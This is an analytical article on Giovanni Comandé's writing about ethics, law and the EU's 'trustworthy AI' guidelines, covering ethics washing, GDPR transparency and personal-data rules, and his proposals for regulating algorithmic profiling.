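# Giovanni Comandé on ethics, law and trustworthy AI

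## The EU's idea of trustworthy AI and Comandé's place in the debate

Trustworthy AI is the European Union's name for artificial intelligence that is lawful, ethical and robust throughout its life cycle. A group of experts working for the European Commission, the EU's executive body, defined the term in voluntary ethics guidelines in April 2019. Giovanni Comandé, professor of comparative private law at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, writes about how ethics and law should govern algorithms together. He argues that the "lawful" part of the definition needs working out in its own right.

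The debate is about what voluntary ethical principles and law can each do that the other cannot. Ethical principles are quick to adopt and reach conduct that no statute covers. A developer can ask whether a product manipulates its users long before any legislature has defined manipulation, but a developer who dislikes the answer can ignore it. Law is slower, and legislators may regulate technology that is already out of date, but a person harmed by a system can go to a court or an authority, and the company has to respond. Delacroix and Wagner (2021) warn that ethical approaches are open to misuse as mere tools for avoiding regulation, unless someone clarifies how they relate to existing law. This misuse is usually called ethics washing, which means talking about ethics to deflect criticism or delay regulation without changing conduct.

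### The 2019 guidelines

The Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018. The 52 members came from universities, companies, consumer organisations, other civil society groups and trade unions. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group at the Commission, describes its work in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The group had to write ethics guidelines for "AI practitioners", meaning the people and organisations that develop, deploy or use AI systems other than as consumers. It also had to write policy and investment recommendations for the EU institutions and the member states.

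The group published a first draft of the guidelines on 18 December 2018, six months after its first meeting, and a six-week public consultation brought in more than 500 comments. The final text came out on 8 April 2019. The group's rules called for consensus and allowed any member to write a dissenting opinion. Nobody did, though one member, Thomas Metzinger, publicly called the result a compromise of which he was not proud, in a commentary carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The relation between ethics and law divided members less than the question of whether to treat artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system able to learn any intellectual task a human can, as an ethical risk. According to Smuha, they argued about that question until the last hour of the last meeting.

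The 41-page guidelines move from the abstract to the concrete, as Ó Fathaigh (2019) explains in *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a short legal summary. They begin with the three components of trustworthy AI, which should be lawful, ethical and robust. It should be robust both technically and socially because systems can cause harm even when everyone involved means well. The first chapter then sets out four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (roughly, that people can understand what a system does and why).

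From these principles the experts derived seven requirements, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises:

- **Human agency and oversight.** People should be able to make informed decisions and keep proper control over the system.
- **Technical robustness and safety.** Systems should be secure, accurate and reproducible, with a fallback plan if something goes wrong.
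- **Privacy and data governance.** This covers the quality and integrity of data as well as legitimate access to it.
- **Transparency.** People should know that they are dealing with an AI system, and should get explanations suited to them.
- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.** Developers should avoid unfair bias and make systems accessible regardless of disability.
- **Societal and environmental well-being.** The interests of future generations and other living beings count here too.
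- **Accountability.** Someone should be responsible for outcomes, outsiders should be able to audit the system, and people should have adequate redress.

The last chapter turns the requirements into a list of questions for practitioners. Organisations tested the list until December 2019, and the group issued a final version in July 2020 as a self-assessment checklist, with a prototype online tool. The developer or deployer fills it in and does not have to show the answers to any authority.

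That follows from the guidelines' status as soft law, the lawyers' term for guidelines, codes and recommendations that no court or authority can enforce as such. The Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, and Smuha points out that its expert groups have no power to make binding rules anyway. She writes that the group went beyond a list of principles partly to keep adherence from becoming "an empty PR-exercise". The experts used some strict wording, writing that work on a system "should not proceed in that form" where no ethically acceptable trade-off between principles exists. But nothing in the guidelines provides for anyone to stop a company that proceeds anyway.

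### The lawful component

The first draft gave trustworthy AI two components. One was technical robustness, and the other combined fundamental rights, applicable regulation and ethical principles, so lawfulness was not a separate component. Many respondents to the consultation objected that the draft conflated ethics and law, and some saw this as an invitation to ethics washing. In response, the group formed a small "legal task force", which went through the text and separated legal obligations from ethical ones.

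The final guidelines therefore treat existing law as a condition that everyone must already meet and that ethical conduct cannot replace. The experts called each component "necessary but not sufficient for the achievement of Trustworthy AI". They wrote that law alone is not enough because laws are "not always up to speed with technological developments" and can be out of step with ethical norms or ill-suited to certain issues. They also said they did not intend the guidelines to replace or deter regulation.

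The guidelines don't explain what existing law requires. A hospital that consults them before buying diagnostic software will learn that it must obey the law, but not which statutes apply, who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis, or which authority it has to deal with. Comandé made this complaint with the comparative lawyer Michele Graziadei in their introduction to a volume of an Italian yearbook of comparative law. Comandé and Graziadei (2020), in *Presentazione*, find it interesting, even paradoxical, that the experts leave the first pillar of the structure unexamined while concentrating on the other two.

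Smuha had already replied in her account a year earlier. She thinks it is misdirected to criticise the guidelines for being non-binding, because the group wrote what the Commission had asked it to write. She adds that a great many EU regulations already applied to AI and that the Commission had never declared a moratorium on new ones. In its second document, published in June 2019, the group urged the EU to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives. Smuha considers ethics and law "both necessary, and neither sufficient".

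This is a good defence of the group, and it refutes any suggestion that the experts as a body wanted ethics instead of regulation. It does less to fill the gap that Comandé and Graziadei noticed, because neither document was meant to tell practitioners what existing law requires. The guidelines advise practitioners on ethics and robustness, while the recommendations deal with law but are addressed to the institutions that might change it.

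The task force also had to deal with the fact that fundamental rights are both moral claims and legal rights. Privacy, for example, is something a designer should respect and a right that a person can assert in court. The group had based its four principles on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and on international human rights law, partly because rights gave 52 people from different backgrounds some common ground. The final text distinguishes the moral sense from the legal one, but it still matters to readers of a guideline which one is meant, since only the legal right comes with a remedy.

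### Ethical principle, legal principle, enforceable rule

Suppose that a bank's software turns down a loan application, and the applicant wants to know why.

She can appeal to an ethical principle. The 2019 guidelines call for explanations adapted to the person concerned, as part of transparency, and a bank that has endorsed them ought to provide one. If it refuses, she can protest to the bank or tell a newspaper, but she cannot bring a claim based on the guidelines alone, because no court or authority can enforce them.

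A legal principle binds the bank whether or not the bank has endorsed it. Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, requires organisations to process such data lawfully, fairly and in a transparent manner. A data protection authority can fine a bank for breaching this principle. But the words "transparent manner" do not specify what a bank must disclose about its credit software. The bank has to interpret them itself, the authority may disagree, and a court may have to decide.

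An enforceable rule settles more of this in advance by specifying who owes what to whom. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, the applicant can ask the bank whether it is processing data about her and obtain a copy. If the bank left a decision this significant entirely to software, she can also demand meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences for her. The bank normally has one month to respond. If it doesn't, she can complain to the national data protection authority, sue the bank, or both.

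People can make the same kind of claim against the state. Comandé and Graziadei give the example of three judgments by the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, from April 2019, December 2019 and February 2020. The judges accepted that public bodies may use algorithms in their procedures, including to mark the exams of candidates for public posts, but they set conditions. The person who receives the decision must be able to get full information about the tool. The public body must disclose that it used an automated process and give meaningful information about its logic. A human being must check the process, and it must not discriminate.

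In the December 2019 judgment the court went further and required the administration to explain its algorithm by translating the technical rule into the legal rule behind it, so that the person affected can read and understand it. The software supplier's wish for confidentiality does not excuse the administration from this duty, because a firm that provides such a tool to a public body accepts the transparency that public bodies must observe. The person affected can therefore go to the administrative courts to demand an explanation from the authority that took the decision. Comandé and Graziadei, like other scholars, add that an explanation of the algorithm is not enough unless people can also know the data that produced the decision.

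The judges drew these duties partly from the GDPR and partly from general norms on administrative action. Courts can thus turn a broad principle into something a person can claim. Comandé and Graziadei agree that such general norms matter, and they point to the Court of Justice of the EU, whose data protection judgments have relied on fundamental rights to great effect. They worry that norms this general do not yet offer a detailed enough working framework for digital technologies, and that individuals can rely on them only in part.

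They compare the situation to road traffic, asking whether a country could leave today's traffic to its constitution, charters of rights and the general rules on civil liability, with no highway code. The code carries penalties and comes with compulsory insurance, but they stress that these rules enable driving, which would hardly be practicable without them. The comparison is useful because it counters the common assumption that ethics guides innovation while law merely restrains it. It is less helpful on timing, because legislators know well how vehicles behave, whereas the experts' remark about laws falling behind technology applies with some force to a detailed code for AI.

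### Comandé's work and the order of events

An argument from traffic rules and insurance comes naturally to a specialist in tort, the branch of private law that decides who must compensate whom for harm. Comandé has been a full professor in Pisa since 2002. His first monograph, in 1999, dealt with compensation for personal injury, and he belongs to the European Group on Tort Law, which drafted a set of common European principles of tort law. He has also long worked on data protection. His CV, published by the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, records that he sat on the Italian government's expert committee for drafting a consolidated privacy statute from 2001 to 2003. Both fields deal with duties that one identifiable party owes to another, which may help explain why a list of values that no one can enforce in court would strike him as unfinished.

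He founded the Lider-Lab, the school's research laboratory for international and comparative law, and directed it from 2004 to 2024. Since 2018 he has also taught legal issues in data science in the informatics department of the University of Pisa. From 2021 he coordinated LeADS (Legality Attentive Data Scientists), an EU-funded training network with a budget of about €3.8 million. By autumn 2019, a few months after the guidelines appeared, a notice in Sant'Anna Magazine had listed trustworthy AI among his research interests.

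Two of his texts matter most here, and they fall on either side of the guidelines:

- **May 2017.** Comandé's chapter *Regulating Algorithms' Regulation?* appears in Cerquitelli, Quercia and Pasquale's *Transparent Data Mining for Big and Small Data* (2017). It concerns what he calls the "classifying society", in which organisations treat people according to data patterns, and it recommends building ethical principles into algorithms as one of four measures.
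- **April 2019.** The expert group publishes the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI.
- **2020.** Comandé publishes the article "Unfolding the Legal Component of Trustworthy AI: A must to avoid Ethics Washing", in the yearbook volume that he and Graziadei introduced.
- **April 2021.** The Commission proposes the AI Act, the EU's binding law on artificial intelligence, which the EU adopts in 2024. Smuha, Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues (2021), in *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI*, treat the proposal as an attempt to supply the "lawful AI" missing from the guidelines, but object that it gives individuals no right to seek redress.

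The 2017 chapter came out 13 months before the Commission set up the expert group and almost two years before the group finished the guidelines. Comandé recommended ethical principles in the chapter, but he could not have been responding to the guidelines or endorsing the EU's version of those principles.

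## The 2017 chapter: ethics as one of four layers of regulation

In his 2017 chapter, Comandé describes a classifying society in which a company can act on a pattern in someone's data without knowing or caring who that person is. He argues that data protection law may miss this because it covers only identified or identifiable people. In response, he proposes four layers of regulation, the last of which is ethical principles.

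The chapter is mostly about dealings between private parties, where one side knows far more than the other, and leaves public authorities aside. Comandé does not object to classification as such or question the benefits of data mining. He notes that merchants have always judged customers by their clothes before naming a price, but companies can now do this to everyone, all the time, at almost no cost.

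### How a company can target people it has not identified

A company first gathers data about people and their devices, often adding more from data brokers, and removes the names or replaces them with codes. It uses these records to build a statistical model, which might link certain characteristics to a readiness to spend money, and then applies the model to new devices as they come online. At this stage the company needs very little data about anyone, because the model already contains the statistical information and a device only has to match a few characteristics. The company feeds the results back into the model, and even wrong predictions help refine it.

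Comandé calls the clusters of characteristics that match a model "anonymities". Using an Apple computer can be one. He cites a 2012 Wall Street Journal report that the travel site Orbitz steered Mac users to pricier hotels. Orbitz only had to know what kind of computer a visitor was using. Someone who has a Mac because an employer requires it gets the same treatment as someone rich, and neither is likely to find out. Comandé calls such small, undisclosed labels "micro-stigmas", and doubts that people will ever organise against them, because they are so scattered. He wants the law to regulate anonymities as well as identities.

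This is also why he expects little from anonymisation. One well-known technique, k-anonymity, alters a data set until each record matches at least k − 1 others on the characteristics that might identify a person. If k is 50, nobody can tell which of 50 people a record belongs to, but a company can still show all 50 the same advertisement or the same high price.

Comandé fears that people will conform to the models over time. If many of someone's friends on a social network have bought a book, a model will predict that this person will buy it too, and the site will promote it. The more often people see only what a model predicts they will like, the fewer chances they have to behave differently, and their behaviour then confirms the model.

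Other scholars had similar worries about data protection law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Privacy Scholarship Research Reporter* (2017), a digest published the same month as the chapter, summarises research that found the GDPR's accountability mechanisms ill-suited to big data algorithms, partly because these algorithms often operate on groups.

### The phone in slow traffic

In Comandé's main example, someone passes through an area where prostitutes work, at night and at the same times every week, for reasons that have nothing to do with sex. Traffic there is stop-and-start, so the person's phone records movements like those of a driver trying to pick someone up. When the phone later connects to the web, an advertising system recognises it by the unique number of a component such as its Wi-Fi or Bluetooth antenna. Because the phone's location record fits the model of a sex addict, its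 owner begins to see advertisements for pornography, dating sites, sexual enhancement drugs and remedies for sexually transmitted diseases.

The system can do all this without the driver's name and without looking up who owns the car or pays the phone bill. It can guess the driver's sex from a pink phone cover.

The driver now has reason to feel uneasy about using the phone in front of a spouse, children or colleagues. Deleting cookies or searching anonymously will not help. Comandé compares this with a police officer who sees the same person in the area week after week and stops them for a routine check. The stop is a small nuisance and may clear up the mistake, but the driver has no obvious way to correct the advertising system. A lawsuit would be hard to win, because the driver would struggle to show that anyone had intruded on their privacy. The company might even be able to protect its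 mistaken inference as a trade secret.

### Does data protection law really stop short?

The argument depends on the step from "not identified" to "outside the law", which is its weakest point. The GDPR covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and its definition includes location data and online identifiers among the things that can identify someone. Comandé quotes the definition but does not discuss recital 26, the passage in the preamble that explains it. Under the recital, anyone deciding whether a person is identifiable must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used, such as singling out". Singling out means distinguishing one person from others, whether or not their name is known.

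On this wording, the phone is a poor example for his purposes. The advertising system recognises one phone among millions and holds a record of its movements over many weeks. Comandé himself explains that such systems can work out where people live from where their devices are at night. A home address and a regular route usually identify one person or household, so a data protection authority would have good grounds to treat the record as personal data.

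The company could still argue that, because the recital mentions singling out as a means of identifying people, telling one device from another is not enough if the company cannot learn whose device it is. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) decided a related question about coded data in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board*.

The case began when the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the audit firm Deloitte, each with a random 33-digit code in place of a name. Only the Board could match the codes to the names. Five people or groups complained that the Board had not told them it would share their comments. The European Data Protection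 Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, sided with them, arguing that coded data remain personal for everybody as long as the key exists somewhere.

The judges disagreed with him on that point. They held that coded data might not be personal data for a recipient such as Deloitte if the recipient can neither undo the coding nor identify who wrote the comments in another way, such as cross-checking with other data. The comments were still personal data for the Board, which had the key, and it should have told people about the recipient when it collected their comments. If the recipient passes the data on to someone who could realistically identify the writers, data protection law applies again. The judges were interpreting a separate regulation for EU institutions, but its definition of personal data is essentially the same as the GDPR's. Chiara (2025), in *Court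 of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection Law*, takes the judgment to mean that whether data are personal depends on who holds them.

Comandé wrote that coded data make it possible to bypass data protection "entirely". That goes too far, since a company that collects the data and keeps the key to the code is still bound by the law. But he was right that a gap exists, because a company that receives only coded records, and has no realistic way to identify anyone in them, may be able to build a model from them without the GDPR applying to it.

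The size of the gap will depend on how regulators and courts treat singling out. Stalla-Bourdillon (2025), in *Between Nuance and Caution*, warns against a formalistic reading of the judgment that plays down singling out when organisations profile people or act on the results. She separates two questions: whether someone can tell the individuals in a data set apart, and whether they can get further information that reveals who those individuals are. Where the potential for harm is significant, she would ask only the first question.

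Her approach would protect the driver. It would probably do less for the Mac user, because the hotel site can group all Mac users together without distinguishing between them. A lawyer could build a case on the IP address the site receives from each visitor, since the Court ruled in 2016 that such an address can be personal data for a website operator with legal means of identifying the visitor. Still, the hotel site is much closer to what Comandé had in mind than his own main example.

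The EU has not amended the definition of personal data since it adopted the GDPR in 2016, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed doing so in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. White (2026) explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that, under the proposal, data would not necessarily be personal just because someone could use them to identify an individual. The European Data Protection Supervisor objected that this "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026), and White reports that this position keeps the existing definition. The European Parliament had not yet agreed on a position. In mid-November, Turki (2026) still described the GDPR changes as planned in *Geplante Änderungen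 der DSGVO*, an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org.

### Reinterpreting existing law

Comandé's first layer holds up even if he misjudged the reach of the GDPR, because much of the law he wants to use applies whether or not the data are personal. He proposes to treat privacy "as a framework", meaning that courts and authorities should read consumer, competition and contract law with privacy in mind instead of applying each field separately.

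Suppose an app will not work unless it gets access to all the personal data on a phone. Data protection law may not stop this if the user has clicked "accept". But a court could find that the clause requiring access is an unfair term, or that the demand is an unfair commercial practice or restricts competition, and the user could then rely on ordinary remedies in contract or tort. Comandé adds that a business may be open to challenge if it targets clusters of data without clearly acknowledging that it does so. This could apply to the hotel site, since consumer law protects customers whether or not the trader knows their names. Such a challenge is far from certain to succeed, though, because, as he points out, some countries, including the United States, allow companies to charge different customers different prices as long as they do not discriminate on prohibited grounds.

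He also thinks that companies take advantage of the divisions between fields of law. Search engines describe themselves as neutral collectors of users' preferences when that suits them, and elsewhere claim a free speech right to arrange results as they like. A federal court in New York accepted the free speech argument in a 2014 case against the Chinese search engine Baidu.

The usual alternative is to give people more information and ask for their consent. Comandé has little faith in it. He cites an estimate that a typical person would need 244 hours a year, about six weeks of full-time work, to read every privacy policy they come across, not counting the contracts that go with them. Yet the Court of Justice assumes a consumer who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". People accept terms they have not read, often because no other provider offers better ones,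 and the law treats them as if they had made a free and informed choice.

### Giving people tools and property

Comandé discusses the second and third layers together because he thinks new rights over data would achieve little without the technology to use them. Companies have powerful tools for collecting and exploiting data, while individuals have almost no tools for controlling it.

For the second layer, he suggests software that works for the user. Businesses cannot lawfully reduce the information they owe consumers, but a program on the user's side could pick out the important parts and compare offers. People could also keep their data under their own control and license access to it. Where a company keeps its algorithm secret, users could pool their experiences and computing power to infer from its results whether it is biased. Comandé admits much of this would need businesses to cooperate.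 He also thinks a different market for data will emerge only if authorities strictly enforce the necessity principle, under which a company may collect only the data it needs to supply its product.

The third layer consists of new rules, including something like property rights for individuals in the data they generate. Comandé's reason is that companies can protect their models and inferences as trade secrets, but the people whose data went into them have no comparable protection. He also suggests exploring whether individuals could protect their anonymities as trade secrets.

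The main objection to property in personal data is that owners can sell what they own. Someone who clicks through a privacy policy without reading it will also click through a contract of sale. They would then be worse off, because the GDPR lets people withdraw consent, but a seller cannot normally take back what they have sold. Comandé cites several scholars with concerns about such property rights, including Julie Cohen, but does not answer them. Legislators could ban outright sales and allow revocable licences, which would fit his licensing idea, but the result would look much like the data protection rights people already have.

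Property is also poorly suited to the problem he describes. Thousands of people use a Mac, and none of them can own that characteristic or prevent the others from revealing it. If one person refuses to sell any data, a company can still build its model from other people's data and apply it to that person. Comandé himself says that a model may be built on data that do not include ours.

### Ethical principles in the design of algorithms

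The ethical layer takes up less than a page in a chapter whose main text runs to thirty. Comandé recommends building ethical principles into algorithms and the services that use them. He gives four reasons:

- Every legal and technical strategy for correcting the imbalance of information and power between companies and individuals had failed so far.
- Reinterpreting the law takes time and needs commitment from scholars, courts and authorities.
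- Ethics and social responsibility were already starting to influence business decisions, and software could help to monitor whether algorithms follow the principles in practice.
- Programmers could adopt the principles as rules of their profession, without needing approval from businesses.

The first two are reasons to try something else, but they do not show that ethics would work better. Elsewhere in the chapter, Comandé writes that the legal duty to collect no more data than necessary never took hold in business practice, partly because authorities rarely enforced it. A company that ignores a legal duty when enforcement is weak has even less reason to follow a voluntary principle.

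Comandé gives no example of ethics changing what a company did. He says monitoring depends on whether engineers can turn the principles into software, and this is much easier for some principles than for others. A program could count how often a system shows advertisements for sexual health products based on location alone, but it would be far harder to write one that determines whether doing so respects the phone's user. The chapter's introduction promises basic principles to govern algorithms worldwide, but he never lists them, so a programmer who wanted to follow his advice would have to choose their own.

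His point about the profession is the most original of the four. The obvious difficulty is that most programmers need no licence. Doctors and lawyers can lose theirs for breaking professional rules, which gives them a strong reason to refuse when an employer asks them to break them. If a programmer declines to build the model that labels drivers as sex addicts, a manager can overrule or dismiss them and give the job to a colleague. Comandé does not say who would adopt the rules, what would happen to a programmer who broke them, or who would protect one who followed them.

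Professional norms could still influence decisions that managers never look at, such as which variables go into a model and how thoroughly the team tests it. Comandé comes closest to practical guidance when he calls for legal and ethical protocols for people who design algorithms. He wants technical means of checking that the protocols work, and results that humans can read even when the model is too complex to follow. Because a learning system changes constantly, he also thinks accountability requires a way to establish exactly which profile a company used for a decision at a given moment.

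Comandé does not treat any of the four layers as dominant. He thinks technology for a data market run by individuals might prompt new business models, but that the first step is to put privacy at the centre of the legal rules. Ethical principles would "complete" the mix, and he never suggests that they could replace the other three layers.

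## The 2020 article: why ethics without law invites ethics washing

When Comandé's chapter appeared in 2017, ethics for AI was still mostly a proposal. By 2020, Google, Microsoft, the Council of Europe and the EU's expert group had published ethical principles. Comandé and Graziadei wrote in their preface that ethics had perhaps dominated the debate too much, at the expense of technology and law, and referred readers to Comandé's article in the same volume, "Unfolding the Legal Component of Trustworthy AI: A must to avoid Ethics Washing". He argues there that companies can misuse the ethical side of trustworthy AI unless someone works out the legal side.

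### The argument step by step

Schneider, in *Legal Challenges of AI Supported Legal Services* (2022), relies on the article in a study of AI tools for lawyers and courts. She teaches law in Milan and co-wrote an article on data protection with Comandé the same year. She gives his title as "Unfolding the Ethical Component of Trustworthy AI: a Must to Avoid Ethical Dilution", but the journal, year and pages match the entry in his CV from the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna. Because she paraphrases him and mixes his points with her own, her study is better evidence of his conclusions than of how he reached them. Together with the preface, it suggests an argument in four steps:

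1. The 2019 guidelines require AI to be lawful, but they explain only what makes it ethical and robust.
2. They use fundamental rights to define ethical principles, which blurs the line between ethics and law. Only law provides rules that people can enforce.
3. Without clear rules, companies are unsure what they have to do. Some do nothing, and others exploit the gaps.
4. A company can then claim to follow a vague ethical framework and reassure its users while it goes on abusing them.

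Schneider also cites Comandé for the point that such companies risk fines or claims for damages under existing law, and that society ends up worse off too. This extends the argument to honest companies, because a firm that follows the guidelines in good faith can still break a law that nobody explained to it.

Her example of enforcement is a British case from August 2020. The Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully, after a Cardiff resident sued with support from the campaign group Liberty. The judges found, among other things, that officers had too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to look for. The police could have ignored the same criticism from an ethics committee.

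The first step is sound, though it's easy to overstate. In *Algorithmic accountability*, the digital rights organisation Access Now considered the ethical framework strong but objected that the guidelines "entirely omit the legal component". The guidelines do mention several laws that apply to AI, including the GDPR, the Product Liability Directive and anti-discrimination legislation, as the law blog Inside Privacy points out in *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. But they only name these laws, so the complaint still stands.

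The second step is more open to dispute, because fundamental rights are law as well as ethics. Comandé and Graziadei themselves cite two Court of Justice judgments that show how powerful these rights can be. In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court held that people can ask a search engine to remove certain results for their name. In *Schrems II* (2020), it struck down the EU's main arrangement for sending personal data to the United States. In both cases, though, the Court relied on detailed data protection legislation, interpreted in the light of fundamental rights, which supports the view that rights need more specific rules alongside them.

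### What "unfolding" the legal component could mean

Neither Schneider nor the preface explains exactly what Comandé means by "unfolding" or lists the legal principles he has in mind. The preface does link his article and two others in the volume to one such principle, that people must be able to know the data behind an automated decision.

In September 2020, Comandé and Denise Amram, a colleague at the Lider-Lab, sent a submission to the Commission. According to Schneider, they pointed out that work on the lawful component had fallen behind work on the other two. Amram (2021), in *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and the Council*, describes their aim as providing "operational tools to link the ethics and the legal dimension". They envisaged several levels of rules, possibly with a general EU regulation on AI and more specific safeguards in national and sector-specific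 law. Soft law would also have a place.

Amram (2020), in *The Role of the GDPR in Designing the European Strategy*, had already worked out her own version. She warns against treating data protection law as the whole of AI law, because AI can affect people's rights even when it uses no personal data. Her proposed regulation would place duties on an "AI controller", meaning whoever decides a system's methods, tasks and goals.

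She then takes six of the seven requirements of trustworthy AI and considers what each would require of the controller. Under fairness, for instance, the controller would have to test a system for discrimination before approving it. A second assessment would look for risks that nobody had predicted, since people have mostly discovered biases after the event. Accountability, the remaining requirement, applies throughout, because the controller would have to be able to prove that it had done all this. The proposal is Amram's, not Comandé's, but it shows how a lawyer could turn a value such as fairness into a duty for a specific party.

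### What counts as ethics washing

Strictly speaking, a company is ethics washing only if it claims to follow ethical principles but doesn't. People also use the term more loosely, so the accusation can mean quite different things.

Ethics washing may mean that a company lied by publishing principles it never intended to follow. To show this, a critic needs evidence of what the managers intended, such as internal emails, and outsiders rarely have any.

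It may instead mean that a company is trying to delay legislation. Its lobbyists tell legislators that no statute is needed because the company already has principles. The company might follow those principles, in which case it is lobbying rather than ethics washing on the strict definition. The evidence would come from lobbying records and what happened to the proposed law.

A company may also be sincere but answerable to nobody. Schneider mentions that Google announced an external advisory council on responsible AI in March 2019 and scrapped it after a week. Google may not have meant to deceive anyone, but the public had no way to make it keep the council. "Ethics washing" is an unfair name for this because it implies an intent to deceive. "Ethical dilution", the term in Schneider's version of the title, fits better because it describes only what happens to the principles.

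Comandé's case for working out the law holds if sincere but unenforceable principles fail to protect people, whether or not any company has lied or stalled. His claim that ethics without law also invites ethics washing needs a further premise, that vague principles make it easy for companies to pretend to follow them. This is plausible, because a company that promises to be fair can defend almost any outcome as fair by some measure. An auditor can, however, check whether a company has kept a specific promise, such as deleting location data after 30 days.

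Some ethical promises can be enforced, however. Schneider notes that a regulator such as the US Federal Trade Commission might treat a company's ethical statements as binding and take action when the company breaks them. Similarly, under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a trader may be misleading consumers if it claims to be bound by a code of conduct and then breaks it. But this rule applies only to commitments that are firm and verifiable, not aspirational. Many AI principles are aspirational, so the exception does little to weaken Comandé's argument. It does suggest that companies and professional bodies could make their ethical commitments more enforceable by writing them more precisely.

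A bigger difficulty is that companies can ignore clear laws as well as vague principles. Comandé had already written in 2017 that authorities rarely enforced the duty to collect only necessary data. Working out the law may be "a must", as he put it in the title of the 2020 article, but it won't prevent ethics washing unless authorities also have the staff and the will to act.

### Critics of the guidelines

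Ramak Molavi Vasse'i, a lawyer, mainly criticised the guidelines for delaying the enforcement of existing laws. Her complaint is close to Comandé's, but it implies a different remedy. Authorities should enforce existing law where it is clear enough, and more legal analysis could become another way of stalling. But someone has to work out what an unclear law requires before authorities can enforce it. Which of them is right therefore depends on the law in question. In 2020, a data protection authority could already tell whether a company had a legal basis for using someone's data, but it was much less clear who should pay for a wrong diagnosis by AI.

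The philosopher Metzinger was unhappy with the guidelines he had helped to write, but in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* he calls them "the best in the world on the subject" and says the United States and China had nothing comparable. He had helped to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out, such as lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. He says members from industry insisted on removing the phrase. He also accused companies of organising ethical debates to buy time.

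Metzinger wanted stricter ethics, whereas Comandé wants a worked-out legal part. Like Metzinger, Access Now complained that the make-up of the group gave industry too much influence. Law would not automatically solve this problem, because companies that can weaken a guideline can also lobby a legislature. But parliaments at least vote in public, and companies cannot opt out of a law once it has passed.

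Metzinger also called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Comandé and Graziadei accept the idea and treat trust as a theme that connects all the articles in their volume. A legal component would partly meet Metzinger's objection, since the law places duties on people and companies, not machines.

Other critics suspected that the expert group saw the legal component as secondary. Smuha offers a more charitable explanation, that the group was taking one step at a time and not belittling the law. She presents the guidelines as part of "a continuous journey towards an appropriate governance framework for AI". The Commission proposed the AI Act two years later, which partly supports her account. The guidelines did not prevent regulation, although nobody can know whether it would have come sooner without them. Still, someone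 harmed by an AI system in 2019 could not rely on the Act, which had not yet been written.

Two other scholars defend ethics against its critics. Elettra Bietti warns against "ethics bashing", the dismissal of moral philosophy along with its misuse, though she also criticizes corporate ethics. Schneider cites her for the point that management influences most company ethics committees, which depend on the company for money and don't have to disclose how they reach decisions. Björn Lundgren defends ethical guidelines against the charge that they are useless.

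Their objections would be serious for anyone who thought ethics worthless because companies abuse it, but they do less to weaken Comandé's argument. He complains that the law is missing, so he can accept that guidelines help a developer who wants to behave well and needs to know what to look out for. His argument concerns developers who don't want to behave well, or whose employers don't want them to.

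### Where the law needs ethics

Comandé has another reason not to dismiss ethics. Schneider cites his article to support the view that ethical principles can help lawyers interpret existing rules and can prompt legislators to change them where necessary.

The hotel site that steered Mac users to more expensive rooms shows why lawyers might need such help. EU consumer law prohibits unfair commercial practices, but no provision settles whether this is one. Judges applying the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive assess a trader's conduct partly by "honest market practice" and "good faith". To do so, they have to decide what a trader owes its customers, for example whether it should tell them that their choice of computer affects what they see. Some of that reasoning will be ethical, even if the judgment cites only law.

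Where there is no rule, a judge can do less, and legislators have to decide whether to make one. They need reasons to think a practice is wrong before they prohibit it, and ethics can supply those reasons. Sartor (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and human rights*, also thinks that law and ethics can work together in governing AI, despite a productive tension between them.

Deciding whose ethics should count is difficult. Schneider points out that a company's principles reflect its own values, and quotes Google's promise to incorporate "our privacy principles" into its AI. If courts interpreted the law in the light of such principles, companies would in effect help to write the rules that bind them. The principles in the 2019 guidelines are a better source, even though industry helped to draft them, because the expert group based them on fundamental rights. This complicates the second step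 of Comandé's argument, where he objects that linking ethics to rights blurs the two. The link may do so, but it also makes the group's principles suitable for a court to use.

### How his position changed after 2017

In 2020, Comandé was still worried about what companies do with patterns in data. Schneider cites the 2020 article on the stigma that can result when algorithms categorize people, a concern similar to the micro-stigmas in the earlier chapter. The preface lists the article among the contributions on the risks that detailed, short-lived profiles pose to individuals and groups.

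In the chapter, Comandé wanted programmers to build ethical principles into their software, partly because reinterpreting the law would take so long. By 2020, he also expected ethics to help with that reinterpretation. This may not have been purely a reaction to the guidelines, because Schneider finds the same idea in Comandé's 2019 chapter on liability for AI.

The article partly completes the 2017 chapter by connecting the ethical layer with the legal ones, but it also undermines some of Comandé's earlier reasons for recommending ethics. In 2017, he saw it as an advantage that programmers could adopt ethical principles without approval from businesses. Schneider now cites him for the point that self-regulation in AI mostly lacks public oversight and so cannot be enforced. A professional code that programmers wrote for themselves would have the same weakness.

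## From ethical principles to enforceable duties

Comandé's other work shows more concretely what a legal component could contain. It deals mainly with the duty to explain an automated decision to the person it affects and the duty to pay for the harm an AI system causes.

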